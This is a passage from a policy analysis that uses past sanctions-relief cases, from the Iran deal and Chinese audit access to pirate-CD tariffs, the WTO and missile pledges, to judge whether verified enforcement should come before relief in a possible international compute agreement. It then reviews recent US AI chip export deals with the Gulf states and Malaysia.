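The Iran nuclear agreement of July 2015, or Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, answered both questions in detail. Iran negotiated it with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It was to limit its nuclear programme and accept extensive inspections, and the others were to lift economic sanctions. The parties divided the exchange into named "days":

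| Day | Date | What was to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Finalisation Day | 14 July 2015 | The parties settle the text |
| Adoption Day | 18 October 2015 | Iran starts to cut back its programme; the US and the EU issue the legal orders for relief, without effect as yet |
| Implementation Day | 16 January 2016 | The IAEA confirms Iran's steps and the relief takes effect |
| Transition Day | 18 October 2023 | The US asks Congress to repeal sanctions laws; Iran seeks ratification of its Additional Protocol |
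| Termination Day | 18 October 2025 | The Security Council closes the case |

Implementation Day had no fixed date in the agreement, since it depended on the IAEA's report. By January 2016 Iran had cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000. It had also shipped some 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and removed the core of its reactor at Arak. The IAEA confirmed this on 16 January, and the UN, the European Union and the United States granted sanctions relief the same day. Iran performed first, but it had about as much assurance as a first mover could ask for at that point, because the gap was only a few months and the terms of the relief were written before it began.

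President Obama used waivers to suspend certain sanctions rather than repeal them, and kept others that concerned terrorism, missiles and human rights. Repeal, the nearest thing to renunciation in the agreement, was to come nearly eight years later, close to the end.

The agreement never reached that stage. President Trump withdrew from it on 8 May 2018, less than 28 months after Implementation Day, and by November his administration had reimposed the suspended sanctions. According to Wasil and colleagues, the administration complained that the agreement did too little to restrict Iran's nuclear programme and did not cover its missiles or its part in regional conflicts. The IAEA had reported that Iran was complying, and Iran continued to comply for about another year. From mid-2019 it exceeded the limits in steps.

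The agreement gave the parties an unusual tool against cheating by Iran, but little against a withdrawal by Washington. Under the snapback in Security Council Resolution 2231, a party to the agreement could notify the council of significant non-performance, and the council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the relief. If it did not, the old UN sanctions returned automatically. A permanent member can normally veto sanctions, but here a veto could only stop the relief from continuing, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran. The delay between notification and restored sanctions, which is L in the earlier formula minus the time needed for detection, was one month.

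Iran had no equivalent of the snapback. If the other side stopped performing, Iran could only treat that as grounds to stop performing too, and it did. The United States tried to use the snapback in 2020, two years after it had left the agreement, and most members of the Security Council replied that it was no longer a party.

France, Germany and Britain triggered the snapback clause on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before it was due to expire on Termination Day. By then Iran held more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, and Israel and the United States had bombed its enrichment plants in June. A resolution to continue the sanctions relief failed on 19 September, and a Russian and Chinese attempt to extend it by six months failed a week later. The UN sanctions returned on the night of 27 September. The clause restored the legal duty to enforce them on schedule,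 but Russia and China, two of the countries whose trade mattered most to Iran, called the step invalid and declined to recognise it.

### American audit inspectors in Hong Kong

The fourth case, like the chip controls, involves the United States and China. Companies that sell shares in the United States must use auditors whom the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US audit regulator, can inspect. For over a decade China kept the board from inspecting auditors on the mainland, citing sovereignty and state secrets. In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that employees had invented about $300 million of sales. That December the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act became law. It required the US securities regulator to ban trading in a company's shares if the board could not inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row.

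The board formally found in December 2021 that it could not inspect firms in mainland China or Hong Kong. On 26 August 2022 it signed a protocol with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. The board said that it alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, and that its inspectors would see complete working papers and could question the auditors' staff directly. The Chinese regulator's account differed in tone, and perhaps in substance. It said the board would get the papers through the Chinese side, which would also take part in the interviews.

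The board settled this through inspections rather than by arguing over the text. From September to November 2022, more than 30 of its staff inspected eight audits by KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong, working in Hong Kong. On 15 December it announced that it had obtained complete access and withdrew its finding from the previous year. The inspectors had found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits. These did not count against China, because the law required only that the board be able to inspect, and the auditors could correct their work later. Such a narrow test is much easier to pass, and harder for the other side to reinterpret, than a demand for "full compliance".

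China also proposed in April 2022 to drop its requirement that Chinese regulators lead such inspections on its territory, and the change took effect in March 2023. In August 2022, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Many observers suspected that Beijing wanted to keep the companies' papers away from the inspectors. If so, China reduced what was open to inspection before it let inspectors in, roughly as India had done with its military reactors.

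The relief only reset the countdown to a trading ban. The act stayed in force, and the board said it would issue a new finding whenever China obstructed its inspections. Two weeks after the December decision, Congress shortened the period before a ban from three years to two, so China faced a stronger threat after complying than before. The board's access had practical consequences. It kept inspecting in 2023 and fined three Chinese audit firms a total of $7.9 million that November.

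Audit access did not protect the companies from other objections. In May 2025 two senior Republicans in Congress asked the securities regulator to delist 25 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Baidu, saying they had links to the Chinese military, an objection that inspecting their accounts could not resolve.

### Does performing first earn lasting relief?

| Case | What came first | Who checked | What relief followed | Did it last? |
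|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2005–2008 | An export control law, a plan to separate reactors, a negotiated safeguards agreement | The IAEA for the reactors; the suppliers themselves for the rest | An exemption from the suppliers' ban and a bilateral agreement | Yes, though some US controls remained until 2025 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Treaty membership and national laws, often late | The OPCW for the treaty; nobody for the relief | A pledge to review export controls | The controls were still there in 2026 |
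| Iran, 2015–2025 | Fewer centrifuges, uranium shipped abroad | The IAEA | UN, EU and US nuclear sanctions lifted or suspended on one day | US relief for less than 28 months, UN relief until September 2025 |
| Chinese audits, 2020–2022 | Access to audit papers and staff | The US audit regulator | Withdrawal of the finding that led towards delisting | Yes, on condition of continued access |

In three of the four cases, the side that went first got the relief it had been told to expect. The exception was the case in which nobody had said who would judge performance or when the controls would end. Iran and China got relief within days of a favourable finding by a body the parties had named in advance. India waited three years for relief that depended on votes in Congress and a consensus among the suppliers, but it knew from the Hyde Act what the United States still required. A clear test and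 a named judge seem to help a great deal in getting relief started.

Performing first does much less to make sanctions relief last than to obtain it. No party had a better record of verified performance in 2018 than Iran, and it lost the US relief anyway. India had left more of its programme outside inspection and has kept its exemption. The difference lies mostly with the states that granted the relief. The United States wanted India as a partner, partly because of China, and American companies and investors hoped to profit from the trade. The US president could end the Iran relief alone by declining to renew the waivers. The suppliers had exempted India by consensus and would probably need another consensus to reverse that decision, although any one of them can refuse to sell. American investors and stock exchanges have also had a reason to support the audit relief, since they would lose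 money if Chinese companies left.

The last section's condition for building capacity first treated relief as a single sum. Iran's experience suggests that its expected duration should be included. Suppose relief is worth 1 to Meldan in each year that it lasts, and let h be the chance that it survives from one year to the next. With δ for the weight that Meldan gives to the following year, the relief is worth

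1 + δh + (δh)² + … = 1 / (1 − δh)

If δ is 0.9 and the relief is certain to last, this comes to 10, the value used before. If there is a one-in-four chance each year that Corvia will reverse the relief, the value falls to about 3.1. Enforcement capacity costs Meldan 4, so Meldan would refuse to build it even if relief were sure to start on time. The chance of reversal has to stay below one in six a year for Meldan to gain from the bargain. (The numbers are again illustrative.) Meldan can limit its losses from a reversal by choosing steps that it can undo, as Iran did when it restarted its centrifuges, but such steps also reassure Corvia less.

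The sanctioning side did not renounce its measures in any of the four cases. The suppliers exempted India from a rule that they kept for everyone else. The Australia Group kept its controls and gave them a new justification. Obama suspended US sanctions on Iran, but his successor left the agreement five years before the date for asking Congress to repeal them. Congress kept the delisting law and made it stricter. Performing first has earned exemptions and suspensions, and even a government with an excellent inspectorate would have little precedent for expecting more.

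The cases also involve less domestic enforcement than they might seem to. Iran's centrifuges and India's power reactors belonged to state bodies, so their governments only had to give orders. China gave foreign inspectors access to private auditors, a form of verification, but did not have to show that its own regulators could discipline anyone. Only India's export law and the national laws under Article VII required governments to control private actors as a compute threshold would. Suppliers accepted India's law largely on paper, and in the Article VII case the controls stayed. The record therefore gives stronger support for requiring verified performance before relief than for requiring domestic enforcement before relief.

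### How far the comparisons carry over to compute

India could divide its nuclear programme into civilian and military parts because a reactor stays where it is and inspectors can account for the uranium that enters and leaves it. A data centre can run commercial and military jobs on the same chips on the same day. China and the United States could still declare some sites military and exclude them, but each would worry that the other would move its largest training runs there. An exemption like India's would be of little use unless the excluded sites were small or the parties could estimate their computing power from outside.

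Factories in many countries make the controlled chemicals, and ordinary industries use them in large amounts. Exporters lose sales when licences are slow, so Australia Group members have a commercial reason to keep the burden light. Chip companies have this reason too, but chips add more directly to a rival's strength than these chemicals do. If the Australia Group kept its controls for about 33 years on goods that matter much less to the balance of power, the United States would probably find chip controls harder to give up. But it would not need the agreement of 42 other governments to relax its own rules.

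The Iran agreement is the best model for the timing of steps, but the relief it gave was unlike chips. Iran received money, oil sales and access to banks, none of which enriches uranium by itself, so the other parties could restore sanctions without first recovering anything they had delivered. Relief in the form of chips could not be reversed this way, so a snapback for compute would have to work faster than Iran's, or apply to goods that wear out or need continuing support.

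The audit protocol most resembles a compute agreement in its parties and in both governments' need for private companies to cooperate. Its stakes were much lower. The United States would let Chinese companies stay on its exchanges if they met its audit requirements, whereas the chip controls, as Sastry and colleagues and others describe them, aim to hold China back. Both governments also had an acceptable fallback, since the companies could move their listings to Hong Kong. The protocol shows that Beijing will let American officials examine sensitive records on Chinese soil when the test is narrow and the benefit immediate. It is weak evidence of whether Beijing would allow inspections of the computers that train its best models.

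In three of the cases, only one side had to change its conduct at home. Nobody asked the United States to open more of its own reactors or audit firms in return. Under a compute agreement, Washington and Beijing would each be waiting for the other's inspectorate as well as its concessions. The chemical treaty is closer to a compute agreement, because the members of the Australia Group took on the same duties under Article VII as everyone else, but they still kept their controls.

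Four cases are also too few to give a rate of success, and all of them began with a bargain of some kind. They exclude governments that distrusted the offer and never performed, which probably makes going first look safer than it is. A different choice of cases could change the tally in either direction. Libya began giving up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in December 2003, and the United States lifted most of its economic sanctions the next year. The Jackson–Vanik amendment of 1974 tied normal trade with the Soviet Union to free emigration. President Clinton found Russia fully compliant in 1994, but Congress did not repeal the amendment for Russia until December 2012, in an act that also imposed new sanctions on Russian officials for human rights abuses.

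## What happened when sanctions were lifted on a promise of later enforcement?

The United States has several times lifted sanctions before the other side began enforcement, the same risk Corvia runs when relief comes first. In February 1995 it cancelled tariffs it had ordered on Chinese goods in return for China's promise to police pirate CD factories. In November 2000 it waived sanctions less than an hour after China promised to control its missile exports. The World Trade Organization (WTO) partly followed the same order when it was founded in 1995. Members immediately gave up the right to retaliate unilaterally, while developing countries had five years to start enforcing intellectual property rights.

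### Pirate CD factories in China

The legal basis for the 1995 tariffs was Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974. *U.S.-China Trade*, a report by the congressional auditor GAO, explains that this section authorises the president to retaliate against a foreign government that violates an international agreement or burdens US commerce with unreasonable or discriminatory practices. Under a companion provision, Special 301, the US Trade Representative (USTR) names the countries that protect American intellectual property worst and imposes sanctions on them if talks fail. Neither provision requires the approval of an international body.

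The United States had already threatened China once with sanctions, worth $1.5 billion, and in January 1992 China agreed to strengthen its patent, copyright and trade secret laws. By 1994 it had met most of these conditions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Trade Agreements*, a 2000 review for Congress. But Chinese officials rarely enforced the new laws. The US Trade Representative counted 26 factories that pressed 75 million pirated discs a year, about 70 million of them for export.

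The 1995 dispute was therefore about enforcement capacity. The USTR's *Determination of Action Concerning the People's Republic of China* (1995) lists too little money and training, gaps in responsibility between agencies, uneven application of the law across provinces, and no effective border control among its complaints. The USTR estimated the damage at $1.08 billion or more a year. On 4 February it ordered 100% duties on an equivalent amount of Chinese goods, starting on 26 February.

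Those goods made up less than 3% of what the United States had bought from China in 1994, but the tariffs would still have been the largest retaliation the US government had ever taken, according to an account in the Congressional Record (1996). China announced 100% tariffs of its own and threatened to cancel billions of dollars in aircraft purchases, the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported. On 15 February Chinese authorities also began a crackdown that closed seven factories, including two of the most notorious. The two governments reached an agreement on 26 February, the day the tariffs were due to begin.

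The Trade Compliance Center's *People's Republic of China Intellectual Property Rights Memorandum of Understanding* (1995) includes a detailed action plan from China. A central body under the State Council would direct similar bodies in at least 22 provinces, regions and cities. Task forces of copyright officials, police and customs officers could enter any premises they suspected, search the books, seal goods and machines, impose fines and revoke permits. A compute inspectorate would need much the same powers. China would finish investigating every suspect production line by 1 July 1995, and discs would carry unique identifiers. The two governments would exchange enforcement statistics, quarterly at first, and US Customs would help train Chinese officers.

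In return, the United States immediately ended its tariff order. The USTR's *Termination of Section 301 Investigation and Action* (1995) explains that it did so "on the basis of the measures that China has agreed to undertake". The USTR would monitor China and could act again if it was dissatisfied. China had done more than promise, since seven factories had already closed, but the nationwide enforcement system that the United States mainly wanted was still largely a plan.

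Chinese officials carried out part of the agreement. They raided shops and destroyed millions of pirated CDs, and the USTR acknowledged significant progress in the retail trade. They did much less about the factories. By June 1995 the press was reporting that some of the closed plants had reopened, and in April 1996 the USTR estimated that about 34 factories were mass-producing pirated discs for export. Exports were at least as high as before the agreement. IIPA (1996), the alliance of American copyright industries, testified that China had failed to control the factories' output. Chen (1997) put US losses at over $1 billion in 1994 and at least $2.3 billion in 1995, though such figures generally come from the industries that were asking for sanctions.

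Local interests probably explain why officials were more willing to raid shops than factories. Beijing relied on people in Guangdong to carry out its promise. The USTR had listed possible conflicts of interest among the weaknesses of Chinese enforcement, and later reported that provincial and local resistance was undermining the central government's reforms. *Evaluation of the Sino-American Intellectual Property Agreements* (1996), a law article, also describes comprehensive laws with spotty enforcement and treats local protectionism as the problem to solve.

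On 30 April 1996 the USTR put China back in its worst category, and soon afterwards it threatened tariffs on $2 billion of goods from 17 June. This time the US waited for results before it settled. When the two governments announced their second accord on 17 June, less than sixteen months after the first, US officials had confirmed that China had closed 15 factories with a capacity of 30–50 million discs a year. According to the Trade Compliance Center's *People's Republic of China Implementation of the 1995 Intellectual Property Rights Agreement* (1996), China had also banned new CD plants and stationed inspectors in every existing one around the clock. The relevant American trade association would check the licence before a factory could press a foreign title. The US also asked Germany, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Sweden to help stop illegal shipments of CD presses, much as a compute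 agreement might enlist the countries that make lithography machines.

The new system had obvious gaps. Chinese customs had seized 80,000 pirated discs since the start of the year, a tiny number compared with the capacity of the closed factories. Charlene Barshefsky, the acting USTR, said that another 15 authorised factories were still running. One was a plant in Guilin. Microsoft executives whom local officials had invited to watch a raid found a line there making 20,000 CD-ROMs a day, some of them copies of Microsoft products, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Averts U.S. Sanctions by Going After CD Pirates*. US consular officials later visited factories in Guangdong and confirmed the closures, but their report suggested that monitoring of production might be inadequate, as the US International Trade Commission noted in its economic review (USITC, 1996).

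Still, enforcement against exporters continued after the threat had gone. The USTR counted 28 more production facilities that China closed between September 1996 and March 1997, and in 2000 it considered that China had "virtually shut down" the illegal production and export of music and video discs. Piracy for the home market remained enormous. The copyright industries estimated that the pirated share of music recordings rose from 56% in 1998 to 90% in 1999, while smugglers brought in more discs from abroad. The Congressional Research Service also describes a two-year court case that Gillette won against a counterfeiter of its razor blades. The counterfeiter was fined $2,400, while Gillette estimated its losses from piracy in China at $20 million. Fines that small deter a company only if the authorities stop nearly every violator.

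### The founding bargain of the World Trade Organization

Washington could still threaten China with sanctions in 1995 and 1996 because China did not join the WTO until December 2001. The United States had given up such threats against WTO members from 1 January 1995. Article 23 of the WTO's dispute rules requires a government that thinks another has broken a WTO agreement to bring a case. The government may not decide for itself that a violation has occurred, or retaliate before the WTO authorises it.

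TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, was part of what the United States and other rich countries got in exchange. It obliges members to give right holders effective court procedures, to let them ask customs to stop counterfeit goods at the border, and to make wilful piracy on a commercial scale a crime. Developed countries had one year to comply. Developing countries had until 1 January 2000 to comply with most of it, and until 2005 to grant product patents in fields they had not covered before. The least developed countries had until 2006, a deadline members have since extended to 2034.

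Some of the relief in the bargain came late. Rich countries had long used quotas to limit imports of textiles and clothing, which they agreed to remove in four steps over ten years. The last step, in January 2005, covered 49% of the trade by volume, so developing countries also waited a long time for something they wanted badly.

Governments passed most of the laws that TRIPS required, though some were late and others followed a lawsuit. In 1995, India did not yet have to grant patents on medicines, but it had to accept applications for them. It failed to create a sound legal basis for accepting them, lost a case that the United States brought, and changed its law in 1999. It introduced full product patents on time, in 2005.

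It is harder to judge how well governments applied these laws, partly because TRIPS requires so little enforcement. Under Article 41, a member need not set up special courts for intellectual property or give it a larger share of its law enforcement budget. In 2007 the United States brought a case against China, arguing that it protected commercial pirates by prosecuting only above certain thresholds, such as 500 illegal copies. The panel agreed in 2009 that members must punish piracy on a commercial scale, but it found that the United States had not proved that the Chinese thresholds were too high. If a compute agreement required only laws and penalties, a government could likewise comply on paper and seldom prosecute anyone.

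The American side of the bargain also had a weakness, because Congress never repealed Section 301. In November 1998 the European Communities requested consultations over it. The European Commission's *WT/DS152* summarises their objection to the strict time limits the law set for unilateral decisions and sanctions. The USTR had to decide within 18 months whether another country was violating US rights under a trade agreement, and a WTO case could take longer.

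In *United States – Sections 301–310 of the Trade Act of 1974*, circulated on 22 December 1999, the WTO panel examined a law whose wording allowed the USTR to find a violation before the WTO had ruled. The panel reasoned that the threat of such a finding could discourage trade, so the wording by itself was presumptively a breach of Article 23. But in 1994 the president had promised Congress, in a statement Congress approved, that the USTR would base such findings on WTO rulings, and American lawyers repeated the promise to the panel. The panel concluded that these undertakings removed the threat and that the law was therefore consistent with WTO rules, but that this conclusion would no longer hold if any branch of the US government repudiated them.

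Europe thus had a promise about how American officials would use Section 301, but the United States kept the power itself, just as it kept the power to control chip exports after the AI Diffusion Framework ended. Officials had already departed from the promise once, in March 1999, when they demanded extra bonds on European goods in a dispute over bananas before WTO arbitrators had decided how much retaliation to allow. A later panel ruled that this broke the dispute rules. For almost two decades after that, the United States mostly took its complaints to the WTO.

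The United States stopped doing so with China in 2018. After a Section 301 investigation into technology transfer and intellectual property, it imposed tariffs of 25% on $34 billion of Chinese goods on 6 July, and by the end of September its tariffs covered about $250 billion. It brought a WTO case about China's rules on technology licensing, but argued that WTO law did not cover most of the other practices. Even if that was right, the tariffs exceeded the limits that the United States had accepted as a WTO member, and a panel ruled against them in September 2020.

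The ruling had no effect, because the United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which could no longer hear cases. The body needs three members to hear a case. The United States had blocked appointments since 2017, complaining that the body exceeded its powers, and from 11 December 2019 only one member was left. A government that loses before a panel can now appeal and leave the case undecided, so the winner never gets permission to retaliate. After this procedure failed, other members began to take back the power to retaliate without permission, which they had renounced. In February 2021 the European Union gave itself the legal power to do so when an opponent blocks a case this way.

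The American renunciation had nevertheless held, with lapses, for 23 years. One reason is that the United States had a substitute for its own threats, because the WTO could authorise it to retaliate. This is close to the order suggested by Downs and colleagues' account of punishment, in which a state gives up its own measures once the agreement includes penalties. The renunciation ended because American officials had come to believe that the substitute did not work against Chinese industrial policy, and they could still use Section 301. The five-year wait for TRIPS enforcement had little to do with it.

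### China's missile export pledge

The United States imposed sanctions in 1991 and 1993 over China's missile transfers to Pakistan. Both times it lifted them after little more than a year, when China agreed to observe the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary group of supplier states (Scoblic 2000, *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*). The transfers appear to have continued, and in February 2000 the United States stopped processing American companies' applications to launch satellites on Chinese rockets.

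On 21 November 2000 China promised not to help any country develop ballistic missiles that could carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. It also promised to publish, "at an early date", a list of goods that exporters could sell only with a licence. State Department spokesman Boucher announced in *State Department Statement on China's Missile Policy* that the United States would waive sanctions for past Chinese assistance to Pakistan and Iran and would resume processing launch licences. He said the reason was China's commitment to strengthen its export controls, so the United States was openly lifting sanctions in exchange for enforcement capacity that China had yet to build. He made clear in the Washington File's *Excerpts of Boucher Statement* (2000) that the waiver did not cover future transfers.

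The US government imposed new sanctions nine months later, after determining on 1 September 2001 that the China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation had taken part in missile proliferation with a Pakistani firm. The State Department's *Bureau of Nonproliferation; Imposition of Missile Proliferation Sanctions Against a Chinese Entity* (2001) barred the company from new licences for missile-related goods for two years. It also applied some of the restrictions to the Chinese government's work on missiles, electronics, space systems and military aircraft. Applications to launch American satellites in China had to wait until Washington lifted the sanctions.

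China denied having broken its promise. Its foreign ministry said it had carried out the policy to the letter and dismissed one newspaper's intelligence reports as "fabricated out of thin air" (Wagner 2001, *Washington to Sanction China, Pakistan for Missile Cooperation*). Part of the dispute was over contracts that Chinese companies had signed before November 2000. Washington would not waive the sanctions until China resolved its concerns about these contracts (Arms Control Association, *U.S., China Continue Missile Proliferation Talks*). Chayes and Chayes would call the promise ambiguous, and the two governments had named nobody to interpret it.

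China published its export controls on 25 August 2002, 21 months after the pledge. The premier had signed them three days earlier, shortly before Richard Armitage, the US deputy secretary of state, arrived in Beijing to discuss a presidential visit (Gordon, 2002, *China Issues Missile Export Controls*). The State Council's *Regulations on Export Control of Missiles and Missile-related Items and Technologies* (2002) were serious on paper. They require a licence for everything on a published list, let the government temporarily control goods that are not on it, and, under Article 18, subject exporters who sell without a licence to criminal investigation. By the time they were published, the United States had stopped giving relief first. American sanctions had been back in force for almost a year, and a formal export control system was one of the conditions for lifting them.

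Chinese officials applied the new law unevenly. In *The Administration's Perspective on China's Record on Nonproliferation* (2006), Paula DeSutter, the State Department's head of verification, testified that Chinese companies were still sending missile technology to Iran and North Korea, and that much of it came from the same "serial proliferators". Chinese officials blamed a young and inefficient licensing system and companies that ignored the central government. DeSutter doubted that a lack of resources could explain all of the transfers, since some of the repeat offenders were state-owned enterprises.

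Twenty years later much of this was still true. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026), official US sources indicate that the Chinese government no longer transfers complete missile systems, but companies and individuals in China still sell missile-related goods. The United States raised a number of cases with Beijing in 2022, most of which remained unresolved, and it imposed sanctions on more Chinese companies in each year from 2023 to 2025. The same report quotes Vann Van Diepen, a former US official, who said in 2017 that when a government fails to stop such trade for 20 years, "over time it becomes a choice". Nearly all of this evidence comes from Washington, which is a party to the dispute. Even so, a shortage of trained officials is a much less convincing explanation for weak enforcement in 2022 than it was in 2003.

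### How much did the order matter?

| Bargain | Relief given | Enforcement due | What arrived | US measures return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate discs | 26 February 1995 | Factory investigations by 1 July 1995 | Shop raids in 1995, 15 factory closures by June 1996 | Threat renewed in April 1996, after 14 months |
| WTO | 1 January 1995 | 1 January 2000 for most developing countries' duties | Most laws by 2005, uneven application | Tariffs on China in July 2018, after 23 years |
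| Missile exports | 21 November 2000 | "At an early date" | Regulations in August 2002, uneven application | Sanctions in September 2001, after 9 months |

The two agreements on pirate discs offer the best comparison, because the governments, the industry and most of the text were the same. In 1995 the United States lifted its tariffs on a promise, and exports of pirated discs did not fall. In 1996 it kept its threat in place until China had closed the factories, and the closures continued afterwards. The change in order may explain the different result, but the threat in 1996 was also nearly twice as large, the American demands were narrower and easier to check, and China's Ministry of Public Security had joined the campaign with tens of thousands of officers. Any of these might have helped even if the United States had again made its concession first.

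The timing of Chinese actions also gives the order some support. The raids of February 1995 began 11 days before the tariffs were due, and the ban on new CD plants came five days before the next deadline. The missile regulations appeared just as a senior American visitor arrived. DeSutter concluded that Chinese commitments on missiles came after American pressure, including actual or imminent sanctions. But she was defending a policy of sanctions, and Washington applied pressure so often in those years that almost anything China did would have come after some of it.

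China's wish to join the world trade system also affected whether it kept its commitments. In an agreement of October 1992, it promised to open its markets, while the United States promised to support its entry and to reduce export controls on computers and telecommunications equipment. By the end of 1993 China had lowered tariffs on 2,898 items, and the USTR soon judged it "substantially in compliance". The Congressional Research Service reports that when China failed to become a founding member of the WTO at the end of 1994, it announced that it would no longer abide by the agreement, and that it resumed only after the settlement on pirate discs. China had carried out at least part of its side first, and it stopped when the benefit it expected did not arrive.

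Later, intellectual property became valuable to Chinese companies themselves. Since 2011 China's patent office has received more applications than any other, and in 2014 the country opened dedicated intellectual property courts in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. The interests of Chinese inventors explain those courts better than any American deadline does. Missile exports are different, because the companies that sell components to Iran make money and China bears little of the harm. In a treaty on compute, Beijing's own wish to supervise its AI companies may therefore matter as much as the order of commitments.

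In the disc and missile cases, the United States had relaxed its measures without renouncing them, so it lost little by going first. It could threaten new tariffs within weeks and deny new licences in a day. It was more cautious in January 2020, when it signed a partial trade settlement with China that included a long chapter on intellectual property. It kept its 25% tariffs on about $250 billion of goods while China carried out its promises. An early concession on chips would be harder to reverse. If Corvia took 14 months to renew its threat, as Washington did over the pirate discs, Meldan would have received about 117,000 H100-equivalents at the illustrative rate of 100,000 a year, and a new ban would not recover them.

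## What order do today's chip deals follow?

In most of its current deals with third countries, the United States asks for safeguards before it releases advanced chips, mainly to keep those chips away from China. It has asked Nvidia for a share of the revenue from its chip sales to China. In a separate truce, the United States suspended one of its own rules while China suspended export controls on rare earths. None of the governments in these deals has promised to supervise its own AI developers.

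### Controls on China since 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first controls in October 2022 and has extended them several times. In October 2023 it added weaker chips. It also effectively extended the licence requirement to 43 countries because Chinese buyers were routing chips through other places, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes.

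One part of the 2022 package did reward good conduct. The United States could tighten restrictions on a company if the company's government prevented American officials from checking how it used the goods, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*. China then let more of these checks go ahead. In August 2023, a few days before the US commerce secretary flew to Beijing, BIS took 27 Chinese organisations off its list of buyers it could not verify. As with the audit protocol, the test was narrow and the reward came quickly, but the reward was ordinary trade and the ban on advanced chips stayed in place.

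### The AI Diffusion Framework

The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 was the closest the United States has come to a published capacity-first offer on chips. It divided the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies could buy almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically nothing. Every other country, including Switzerland and Malaysia, got a quota of about 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027. The White House said a government could double its quota by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security.

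Companies could qualify for much larger amounts if their data centres met American standards for cyber and physical security, staff vetting and reporting. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the aim as giving large clusters to those "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations".

A country in the middle tier therefore knew roughly what it had to do and what it would get. China had no such route, so for China the framework was still a denial control. The conditions covered theft and smuggling, and did not limit what a middle-tier company could train on the chips it received. The framework used a figure of 10²⁶ operations only to decide which model weights needed an export licence.

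Nobody found out whether the offer would have worked, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with most of the framework, that it would not enforce it. A government that had started to prepare in January 2025 would have lost its reward within four months. Industry and several US partners had protested against the framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS formally repealed it only in November 2026, removing the country tiers, the control on model weights and the special authorisation for secure data centres, among other provisions, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

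### The Gulf deals

President Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia on the day his administration dropped the framework, and individual deals soon replaced it. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of US technology. The two governments also announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates agreed to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure in return for chips, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026).

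The United States then released the chips gradually, granting the first licences in the autumn of 2025. In November it authorised up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, for G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and the same number for Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements. Under American pressure, G42 had already given up its holdings in Chinese companies and begun to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024.

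A larger concession followed in July 2026, when BIS moved the Emirates into a country group it generally reserves for close allies. BIS still required licences for advanced chips, except for approved buyers. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) lists those buyers as Emirati government agencies, eight American companies and their subsidiaries, and, for 270 days, G42 and its subsidiary Core42.

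The two Emirati companies will lose their approval on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026). To keep it, they must either become "U.S. companies" or apply again, and BIS will then consider how well they can comply and have complied so far. If they became American companies, Washington would have direct authority over them and depend less on regulators in Abu Dhabi.

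This is a staged exchange, with an expiry date that lets Washington withhold something at the next step, but the standard for that step is vague. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls the application process undefined and predicts limited benefits for some private companies at first.

It is also hard to say how much the safeguards contributed. BIS cited the Emirates' commitment to prevent diversion, but also their military partnership with the United States, including support for a US operation called Epic Fury. Another country could build equally good controls but be unable to offer military support or investment on that scale. The July rule covers only the Emirates, and the Saudi arrangement still rests on licences for particular companies.

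### Did Malaysia's controls earn it any relief?

Malaysia went further than the Emirates in building its own controls, but there is little evidence that it was rewarded. In early July 2025 the Trump administration was drafting restrictions on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand because it suspected smuggling to China, according to The Decoder's *US government plans new AI chip export controls targeting Malaysia and Thailand*, which cites Bloomberg. On 14 July Malaysia announced that the export, transshipment and transit of high-performance American AI chips required a permit and at least 30 days' notice to the authorities. The trade ministry could act at once because it relied on a 2010 strategic trade law.

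Malaysia gave Washington a broader commitment in their trade agreement of 26 October 2025. It agreed to cooperate with American export controls on sensitive technology and to keep its companies from undermining them. In return, the United States exempted some Malaysian products from its 19% tariff, but it did not promise to keep chip sales free of licences. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister added that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

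About a week later, on 16 November, BIS released a rule that requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) describes all five as presenting "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Singapore had charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, and the rule treats it the same as the other four countries.

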